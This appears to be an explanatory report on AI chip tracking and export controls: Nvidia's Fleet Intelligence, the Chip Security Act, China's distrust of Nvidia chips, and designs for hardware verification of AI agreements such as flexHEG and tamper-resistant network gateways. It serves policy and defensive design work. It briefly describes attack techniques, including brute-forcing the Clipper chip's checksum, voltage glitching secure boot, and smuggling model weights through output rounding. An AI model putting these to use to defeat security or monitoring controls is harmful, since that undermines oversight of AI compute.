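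The most careful public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares tracking methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and favors timed signals backed by physical inspections over other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in for examination. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial" and says the system should produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also identifies significant shortcomings that limit the system's value and says public debate has given them too little attention.

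CSET's researchers recommend that a trusted third party run the landmarks and the servers that collect the replies, so that no company has a conflict of interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would certify this third party. An American regulator would probably consider the arrangement neutral, but Chinese data centre operators would see a contractor that answers to the government restricting their supply of chips.

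### What the timing reveals, and why it is not a kill switch

Each reply shows that a chip with a known identity is switched on, connected to the internet and within a certain distance of the landmark. It contains nothing about the model the chip is training or the data it is using. Over months, however, the replies would reveal how many advanced chips each area has and when they arrived. A government might want to keep that private even if the chip did exactly what its maker declared, much as Iran asked the UN's nuclear inspectors in 2026 to keep accurate information about its programme confidential.

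This exchange cannot turn the chip off. A chip that ignores the landmark keeps computing, and the landmark records only that it got no answer. A kill switch would need a separate mechanism, such as a licence check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same point against Nvidia, which has treated tracking and backdoors as one problem of foreign trust. According to the article, timing checks need neither of the features that Nvidia warned about, and the Chip Security Act requires neither.

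A Chinese official could reasonably still be worried. Nvidia would supply the software that answers the landmark, and anyone who can update it could add functions later. The politicians who promote tracking have also asked for more. Foster's 2025 plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and in November 2026 he said that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, with the licence verified before a chip could connect. If Congress passed such a law, whether the software only checked a chip's location or also acted as a kill switch would depend mostly on the next firmware update.

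### Nvidia's reply and the Clipper chip

Nvidia answered on the evening of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* on the company's blog. He wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He was also addressing people in Washington who wanted the government to require such functions. He rejected the comparison with the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can leave it off.

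He cited the Clipper chip as a historical warning. In April 1993 the White House proposed that makers of secure telephones use an encryption chip that the NSA had designed. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and officials with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt a call. At the start of a call, each chip sent a block of data containing the chip's identity, so that officials would know which chip's key to request, and an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was correct.

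In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could therefore try random blocks on a chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and send that block at the start of the call. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the government would have no usable copy of the key. Few people bought the product, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

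Reber used the episode to argue that built-in access creates weaknesses that attackers can exploit and destroys customers' confidence. The history supports his point about confidence, since the government openly announced that Clipper gave it access and most customers stayed away. It gives less support to his point about weaknesses, because Blaze's attack let users escape the government's monitoring but did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. A host that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would have the same motive as Blaze's caller, so Clipper is at least as much a warning to inspectors who rely on a weak check as it is to customers.

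Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose location checks, which had little to do with whether they were dangerous. A company that sells around the world loses customers if they believe its products send information to Washington, and the Chinese government had just raised that suspicion in public. That doesn't make Reber wrong about kill switches, and the altered constant in Juniper's firewalls is better evidence for his view than Clipper.

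### Software that tracks Nvidia's chips

Asia Times reported that in May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said tracking AI servers weighing several tons should not be difficult but finding the chips after their sale was impossible. Nvidia's public position has since changed. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the company told others that location-verification software was "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could also indicate which country the chips are in.

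Foster gave a more direct account in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. He said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could implement the Chip Security Act's measures, and he remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and the only witness who has spoken, so his account would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the company's reported statement on feasibility and with what Nvidia did less than three weeks later.

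On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software helps customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about a third of the number of H20s in the single order of July 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software judges location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays. The chip industry's trade association had in March called signal timing potentially infeasible, but Nvidia was now about to require some customers to use a product that included it.

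The requirement also weakens the distinction Reber drew. He had defended optional software under the owner's control, but a neocloud in Singapore that must run Nvidia's tool to satisfy American auditors has little choice. Fleet Intelligence is still not a kill switch, and Nvidia has not said that it can disable anything.

Politics explains much of the timing. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of an affair with an executive at one of Nvidia's customers. Some accused the executive of spying for China, but US intelligence agencies have made no official finding and Beijing rejects the charge. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and the new rules came a day before he was due to begin a series of congressional hearings. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) calls them a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser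 restrictions. In his written testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling and conceded that no company could stop it alone.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on 9 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties followed on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill aimed to catch chips that smugglers divert to China from countries that may legally buy them. Nvidia was selling the H20, the chip in dispute, to China with American permission, so a check showing that an H20 was in China would not have shown any wrongdoing.

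According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act did not mandate kill switches and prohibited any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A revised House draft of 15 July 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) opens with the hope that American technology will be the foundation of AI worldwide and that the United States can foster goodwill. Nvidia also wants American technology to be that foundation, but argued that suspicion of tracking would drive customers elsewhere.

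Industry groups opposed the bill on practical grounds. That July the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and the technology lobby TechNet called its requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association described the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund replied that the industry was demanding proof at global scale before allowing anyone to deploy the technology, and that this made the proof impossible to obtain.

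Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist on AI, told Asia Times that any system holding chip locations would become a target for hackers. He also expected false alarms, which law-abiding companies would bear the burden of reporting. Other critics argued that location checks would come too late, because Chinese companies would already be using the chips by the time anyone found them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the bill who has no legal training, quotes the main passages and compares the deadlines with those in the May 2025 version.

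| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms after the assessment | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years |

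The committee's bill might not add any new function to chips, because it defines a security mechanism broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical audits, and lets the Commerce Department choose among them. A company might satisfy the law with periodic inspections of its customers' data centres. Rehman complains that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. The bill would also let the department keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported, whereas the timing check might reveal only the country.

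In July 2026 senators prepared to fold this bill and two others into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia and its competitor AMD were still lobbying the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

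The scandal improved the measures' chances in Congress. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The measures needed only his approval to join the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal writes that the tracking provision would instruct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final law may still leave the choice open. Congress had not yet passed the bill in early December.

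### Malaysia and the Gulf

Officials outside China have also resisted checks by an American supplier. In 2025, Nvidia began visiting customers after delivery to confirm that its chips were still there. Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer, told two House committees in December 2026 that Malaysia's government had blocked access to one site. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws on the transcript. Teter responded to the blocked access by adding the customer, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, to a list of firms Nvidia would not sell to.

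Malaysia may have been defending its authority over its own territory, protecting a local business, or both. Although the refusal did not concern hidden functions in a chip, it exposes a weakness in CSET's preferred system, which uses physical inspections to follow up suspicious signals. A landmark can query a chip in another country without the host government's permission, but an inspector cannot visit a building there if that government refuses. The new American rules will test this relationship further. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects them to affect Nvidia's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore especially.

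Gulf states have accepted American conditions to get chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each for up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. Neither country could make such chips itself, so their acceptance is stronger evidence that they wanted the chips than that they trusted the supplier.

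### Was China's distrust a pretext?

Chinese officials may have summoned Nvidia because they feared a backdoor, wanted something to trade in negotiations with Washington, or wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Their later decisions make some of these motives more plausible than others.

On 10 August 2025 a social media account linked to Chinese state television argued that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Two days later Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. The pressure worked, and Nvidia told investors in November that it had sold only about $50 million of H20s in the latest quarter, against the $3.6 billion of chips it had ordered in July. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the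 Chinese market. In November news reports described an order for state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. In January 2026 China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy it, the Washington Examiner reported, citing Reuters. Reuters' sources described the approval as a shift in position while Beijing tried to balance its need for AI chips with support for its own industry.

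| When | Nvidia product | What Chinese authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | H20 | Summoned Nvidia and urged companies not to buy |
| September 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D | Told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering |
| November 2025 | All foreign AI chips | Kept them out of state-funded data centres |
| January 2026 | H200 | Allowed three large companies to buy |

Fear of a backdoor explains the rules for government work and state-funded data centres well. It also fits a longer history, including China's development of its own alternative to the TPM. But it cannot explain why officials refused the H20 and then admitted the H200, since both chips came from Nvidia and the American tracking bills were still pending. If Nvidia had hidden a kill switch in its products, depending on the more powerful H200 would have been more dangerous.

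The difference makes sense if officials were weighing the risk against the benefit. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, but that Chinese companies still preferred the H20 for its faster memory and Nvidia's software. China therefore gave up relatively little by refusing the H20, and the refusal sent orders to Huawei. According to the Financial Times, regulators had concluded by September that Chinese chips matched the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China. No Chinese company could match the H200 at the time, and Chinese officials allowed some sales of it. American officials gave China another reason to refuse the H20 by saying that its sales would help to curb Huawei's growth.

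China's treatment of other American companies fits this explanation fairly well. China barred Micron from critical infrastructure after a review, and Chinese customers could buy similar memory chips from South Korean and domestic makers. When an industry association with official backing called for a review of Intel, whose processors are harder to replace, the government took no substantial action. Two companies are a small sample, and the Micron decision came during a dispute over American export controls.

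Some evidence suggests that China was bargaining. The summons came two days after the talks in Sweden, and China's competition authority announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia on 15 September 2025, during another round of talks in Madrid. However, a government that wanted to use the H20 as leverage would presumably have valued access to it. China's commerce ministry denied asking the United States to lift the ban. Refusing the H20 may still have helped China get the H200, whether or not officials planned this.

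Chinese companies showed little fear of Nvidia's hardware. Their demand for H20s led Nvidia to order hundreds of thousands, and Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Some Chinese AI firms also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, whose operators could cut them off even if the chips had no kill switch. The companies' willingness to buy mainly shows that they, like Crypto AG's customers, had no equally good alternative. It does not show that the chips are safe, and companies are not responsible for state security.

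China has another reason to oppose tracking, even if it does not believe the chips contain backdoors. Working location checks would help the United States find smuggled chips and close a source of supply that China still uses. When the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three chip bills in July 2026, its spokesman, Liu Chang, spoke of disrupted supply chains and free trade. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes him at some length, and none of the quotations concerns spying or remote shutdown. This omission is only weak evidence that Beijing's objection is about supply, because the embassy was responding to all three bills at once. But one of those bills would have mandated the tracking that the CAC had complained about a year earlier.

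Teter's testimony includes an older example of the worry about losing access. In 2020 Nvidia needed Chinese approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, and agreed to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel. Teter believed Chinese regulators feared that a move to the United States could cut Chinese customers off from the technology. That fear was about American law, and the United States later used export controls, which require no hidden function in a chip, to restrict sales of AI chips abroad.

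The distrust was probably sincere, but it determined which chips China bought only when the country could do without them. Calling it a pretext is fairest for the H20, which officials had good industrial reasons to refuse anyway, and less fair for government systems, where China has preferred domestic security technology for decades.

Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. If the defence bill passes with all three measures, Washington will require location tracking or inventory checks on exported chips while barring the newest ones from China. Chinese buyers would have no chance to show whether they would accept a declared tracking function to get the chips they most want.

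## Proposed verification chips and how their designers answer distrust

Some engineers who design verification hardware cite rigged security products as a reason for their choices. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention speculation that the NSA weakened both Dual EC and the older Data Encryption Standard. They warn that a planted flaw might be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences than in a cipher, and propose a device with a fully public design. Other researchers would rather not depend on the AI chip at all, and suggest re-running some of its work elsewhere or measuring it from outside.

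### FlexHEG, a sealed module beside the AI chip

Aarne and Petrie's device is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The AI researcher David Dalrymple came up with the original concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research.

A flexHEG device puts an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside one sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside. It can read all data and instructions that go in or out and sign statements about them with a private key.

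Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and a company trains a model for 70 days on 10,000 chips that each do a thousand trillion operations a second. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, about 6 × 10^21. The processors exchange signed counts, add them up to about 6 × 10^25, and sign a statement that the run used fewer than 10^26 operations. The inspector checks the signature and learns that the run was under the cap, without seeing the exact total, the data or the model.

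If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper response wipes the private keys. It could also blow fuses in the AI chip and permanently disable it. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think that an agreement that only checks past conduct wouldn't need the fuses, as long as an opened enclosure shows signs of tampering. A promise about future conduct needs them, because an owner could otherwise break into the enclosure and keep using the chip.

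In its simplest form, the device only reports, and the chip will run anything. The same hardware can also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training runs whose owner has no current licence or halting training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind every device equally from discretionary powers, which let some party restrict or shut down a particular user's chips. Such a discretionary power is a declared kill switch.

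### An open design and the chip that leaves the factory

The case for flexHEG depends heavily on openness. Any state could have its own engineers read the design of the guarantee processor and its firmware. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the security requirements, Dalrymple (2025) insisted that the hardware must not contain a covert surveillance channel or compromise the owner's trust. He cited HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs.

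An open design would have helped Crypto AG's customers a great deal. Dual EC's design was open, but its users still could not tell from it whether anyone knew the secret number behind Q. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international review in which the designers justify every choice to suspicious partners. In such a review, the NSA's refusal to explain how it made Q would have been a reason to reject Dual EC.

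However, reviewing the design cannot show whether the chip in the data centre matches it. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to check that the scanned layout of a finished chip matches its design file. Petrie and colleagues concede that an early flexHEG system, built from commercial parts, would not be entirely trustworthy because its production would have had no international supervision. NIST regards hardware Trojans as mainly a risk during design and manufacturing, so the factory would be the right place to look for them.

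Aarne and Petrie propose close supervision of manufacturing. Machines could be locked so that they make only the approved design unless a representative of an international body authorises a change, and each bloc would have cameras and staff on site. Every guarantee processor would go to a randomly chosen laboratory, independent of the manufacturer, for testing and then to a randomly chosen customer. A laboratory would also test about one finished device in a thousand exhaustively, including detailed imaging of the chip. They calculate that if an attacker slipped 1,000 rigged devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. That chance depends heavily on the number of rigged devices.

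| Rigged devices in production | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Aarne and Petrie themselves say that breaking a limit on AI development would require many compromised chips, but extracting a powerful model might require only one. Testing a sample of chips therefore protects the limit fairly well but does almost nothing to protect the model. Random delivery helps protect the model, because an attacker with one rigged device could not choose which data centre received it. The percentages also assume that the laboratory recognises a rigged chip when it has one. The look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found make this less certain.

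Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to defeat several of these safeguards at once, which they consider extremely difficult even for a few chips. That argument is persuasive if the attacker is an outsider. But a government with the factory on its territory can put pressure on the staff, the machine operators and perhaps the nearest test laboratory. The protection then depends largely on the factory's foreign staff and on laboratories abroad.

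### What a rigged AI chip could still do

Even if the guarantee processor were trustworthy, only the AI chip's maker would know the design of the chip inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne prefer a design they call Interlock, which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the AI chip's data path, so the checks do not depend on what the AI chip reports about itself. They suggest building it into the network interface controller, which connects AI chips to one another, because outside firms might be able to do that without the chip maker's help.

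Open hardware beside a closed chip protects the inspector better than the host. If an American chip maker had rigged its chip to under-report its work, Interlock would probably expose the discrepancy. For the host, the guarantee processor could block an undeclared command from outside, but a trigger hidden in ordinary data, like the three bytes in the *VeriChat* example, would pass through and could still disable the chip.

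One answer is for the host to use AI chips it already trusts. Petrie and Aarne note that add-on hardware might be especially important for countries that may not buy Nvidia's newest chips. A Chinese data centre could then run Chinese AI chips with jointly approved monitors attached, so China would not have to trust American AI chips.

### Two blocs, two processors

Where review is not enough, Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals design the parts together from scratch. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography and engineers cannot prove an enclosure correct as they sometimes can a program.

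If the blocs cannot cooperate even that far, each could supply its own guarantee processor, built to the same specification. Every message would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A processor that secretly added something to a message would cause a mismatch, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's chip. Other countries could also rely on the device unless the two blocs colluded. The enclosure would also have to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps with one bloc's casing inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie guess that this duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price.

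This arrangement guards against leaks and false reports, but it makes sabotage easier. Either bloc could build its processor to give a wrong answer on a secret signal, and the mismatch would lock every device that received the signal. A device that raised an alarm without locking would remove that danger but let a cheat keep working until someone investigated. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the matching for later work.

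They also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then have a strong reason to build enclosures the other cannot open. They reject the same exchange for guarantee processors because a flaw in the licensing function could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### Who signs the updates

Petrie and colleagues do not settle who should sign the guarantee processor's firmware. The options range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. They also suggest that devices might have to install an update regularly, for example every three months, or stop working. This would keep security fixes current, but devices would shut down if the required signers could not agree on an update in time.

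Suppose five states hold signing keys and an update needs four signatures. No state can rewrite the rules alone, but any two can block an update by refusing to sign, and after three months without one, chips would stop in all five countries. In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie discuss extending an update's lifetime during a dispute and falling back on a baseline set of rules. Those provisions would make refusal less damaging, but would also make it easier for states to block a stricter rule.

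A device that only reports avoids most of this trouble. Petrie and colleagues say it would give states no new coercive power. Someone would still have to sign security updates, though, and if owners could decline them, devices with known flaws would remain in use.

The manufacturers of today's AI chips hold the power to sign their firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that modified firmware could make existing chips depend on periodic authorisation without any new hardware, but that the chip's designer would probably have to help. They also warn that if an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage while secure boot is checking a signature, an unprotected chip may accept firmware that nobody approved. A host with physical control of thousands of chips would have many chances to practise this attack.

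### Re-running work in a data centre both sides trust

Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a way to check a data centre's work without attaching a module to every chip. The owner keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and an inspector picks some entries. A separate data centre, which both sides trust not to leak, reruns those jobs with the same code and data and compares the results. If they match, the inspector adds up the chip-hours the declared jobs needed and checks that too few remain for a forbidden training run.

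The inspector does not need to see the code or the model, because only the trusted data centre handles them. That data centre could be small, since it repeats a sample of the work, and both sides could afford to guard it. Scher and Thiergart still call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order".

The trusted data centre also needs chips, and these could be rigged too. Chips rigged by the host could report matches that never occurred, while chips rigged by the inspector's side could copy the host's models. Cankaya and colleagues suggest two solutions. The two sides could run the jobs on identical chips without trusting them, and control everything that leaves the building. Or they could imitate the chips' arithmetic in software on other machines, although researchers have so far simulated only individual parts of such chips.

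Scher and Thiergart put great weight on the supply chain. Inspectors' counts of chips in declared data centres are useful only if nobody diverted other chips on the way, and chips' reports of their own location are useful only if every chip left the factory with the right mechanism and adequate protection. One dishonest designer, manufacturer or shipper could defeat either check, because the firms after it would not know that chips had been rigged or diverted.

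*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the small number of firms in the chip supply chain as an advantage, because a few factories are easy to watch and hard to copy in secret. It acknowledges that China is building its own chain. Having few firms also makes the chain easier for the governments that control it to compromise, which could worry a host country.

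Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors access to data centres can often replace technology. They would let inspectors visit, count chips and install security cameras now. They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text of conversations with users, but not the large updates that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model. Inspectors would need to see and keep watching the equipment, but they would not need the code or any report generated by the AI chip.

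### Six layers of evidence

After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues combined these ideas into a six-layer proposal covering projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would confirm that declared work was done as described, test whether the resulting models obey the rules, account for the remaining computing time in known data centres, and make sure that there are no hidden data centres.

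| Layer | Source of the evidence | Whom the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | The AI chip's maker |
| Network taps | Copies of data sent between chips | The makers of the taps and of the analysis equipment |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, with some work re-run | The makers of the sensors and of the trusted cluster |
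| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | The informants |
| Interviews | Consistency of staff accounts | The interviewers' ability to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and interception | The inspector's own agencies |

Only the first layer needs a trustworthy AI chip. Baker and colleagues rate this layer as potentially the most precise, but list untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems. The taps and sensors could be designed with security as the main goal and fitted to chips already in use. The three layers based on people need little new technology, but whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

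Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, and that the six layers would be largely independent. They could lose that independence if the taps, the sensors and the trusted cluster all contained processors from the same supplier. The hardware layers are also immature, and Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around them until researchers solve many problems, including building suitable taps and working out how much electricity a declared job should use.

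They also see a risk that verification could work too well, exposing secrets and centralising power, so they would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues have specified one version of a network tap in more detail than most proposals do. Their device sits on the cables between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. It hashes all the data that passes through and sends the inspector only the hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking.

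The device also has to stop hidden messages, which a sender can encode in internet traffic fields that can be filled freely or in the intervals between messages. It overwrites those fields and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Unlike the warden in Simmons's puzzle about two prisoners, who could read the letters but not change them, the device rewrites everything that does not affect a message's meaning.

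Overwriting the fields requires random numbers, and a generator supplied by one side could be another Dual EC, so the two sides make the numbers together. Each side's generator commits to a number without showing it, then both reveal their numbers. The device combines them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the Chinese number is 1011 and the American one is 0110, the result is 1101. Even if Washington could predict every American number, it could not predict the result as long as the Chinese numbers were random.

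To check the hashes, each side uses optical splitters, passive parts that send some of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. The host sees exactly what goes to the inspector, and the inspector sees whether the host has altered it. A splitter has no processor that could hide a function. The scheme still contains many processors, but each side can watch the ones it does not trust.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's answers. The same question can produce slightly different results each time because of how chips round numbers, so an inspector who re-runs it has to tolerate small deviations. A cheat could hide information in those deviations, at roughly 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). In the worst case, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly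 repeatable answers would close most of the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for this.

Faked breakdowns are a much smaller problem, because at normal failure rates a data centre of that size could signal only about a thousand bits a day by choosing when an answer breaks off. The device does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, so a host that feared a kill switch in its AI chips would get only partial protection. The host would also have to block radio signals and other routes around the cables.

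### One false declaration

Suppose a government tells inspectors that 10,000 AI chips in a data centre spent 90 days answering users' questions, when half of them were training a forbidden model.

The chips' signed records would show the training program, unless the accused government had stolen the signing keys or had the chips rigged. If a company under its control made the chips, the government could order the company to falsify the records. If an American company made them, the inspectors would have more reason to believe the records, but the accused government could say that Washington had forged them. Third countries would have trouble deciding whom to believe.

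Taps between chips that are training one model together would show them constantly exchanging large updates, which does not look like many separate conversations. The government could try to disguise the updates, and nobody yet knows how to prove from captured traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared job.

The sensors make secret training harder to hide. Power meters show that all the chips were busy, so the data centre must account for 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. The government would have to invent enough conversations to fill the 10.8 million chip-hours spent on secret training. If inspectors re-run ten records, each with an even chance of being false, the chance that they find no false record is about one in a thousand. A careful cheat would prepare fake records that survive re-running, and Baker and colleagues list detecting them as an open problem. A cheat could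 also falsify only one record in a thousand. Inspectors would then need thousands of checks, as they would for rigged chips, but the cheat would gain little computing power for secret training.

One of the engineers who ran the training might report it or contradict a colleague in an interview, though fear of government punishment might keep them silent. Foreign intelligence might intercept messages about the project. If the training took place in a secret building with unregistered chips, the chip records, taps and sensors at the declared site would show nothing wrong. Only human sources, intelligence or the tracking of chips from the factory could then reveal it.

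### Who carries the risk

The table compares the possible makers of a monitoring device attached to AI chips.

| Maker of the device | Main risk to the host | Main risk to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector's side | Leaks, forged evidence and, if the device can enforce rules, shutdown | The host alters the device after delivery |
| The host's side | Others may not believe its honest reports | False reports built in from the start |
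| Each side, one processor each | The other side locks the device or withholds repairs | The same |
| A third country | The inspector secretly controls or hacks the maker | The host secretly controls or hacks the maker |

When the inspector's side makes the device, it faces less risk than the host, because it can examine returned samples for tampering, while the host has to search for functions that the designers built in. Choosing copies at random reduces both problems, unless every copy has the same flaw.

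A third country looks attractive because neither rival openly controls it, but it could still exploit rigged products. Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland, and the Swiss intelligence service knew about the company's weak machines and used them. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities, along with ways for manufacturers to share production data without revealing trade secrets. Such an authority would reassure rivals only if they could inspect its work, for example by placing their own staff in the factory, as Aarne and Petrie propose.

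Letting countries use their own components would ease some of these concerns. China already accepts TPMs that use Chinese algorithms, and it could also insist on its own random number generator or processor in a monitoring device. The inspector would then want its own duplicate, which leads back to a design with two processors that must agree.

### Prototypes, funders and official positions

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* ranks mechanisms by feasibility. Those closest to ready mostly help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. Treaty verification would most need on-chip operation counters, proofs of how a model was trained and hardware off-switches, all of which still require research and development, as do flexHEG claims.

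Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that changes built into chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work to displace older hardware at the frontier of AI. Add-on devices would be quicker, and a prototype that measures a chip's power use already exists. Cankaya and colleagues have tested part of their gateway as a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. They cite existing network equipment that reaches such speeds, and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

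The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Hardware AI Governance Lab* describes a new research group in Oxford that expects to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and to support prototypes later. The group's affiliates include James Petrie of flexHEG, Naci Cankaya of the gateway design, Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report, and Aytunç Ilhan. The field is small, so a foreign government should not count endorsements among these papers as fully separate opinions.

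Funding comes from ARIA and a few smaller efforts. The call for proposals *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered money for a full prototype of location checks based on signal timing. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple asked for a dedicated public research programme modelled on DARPA, the US military research agency.

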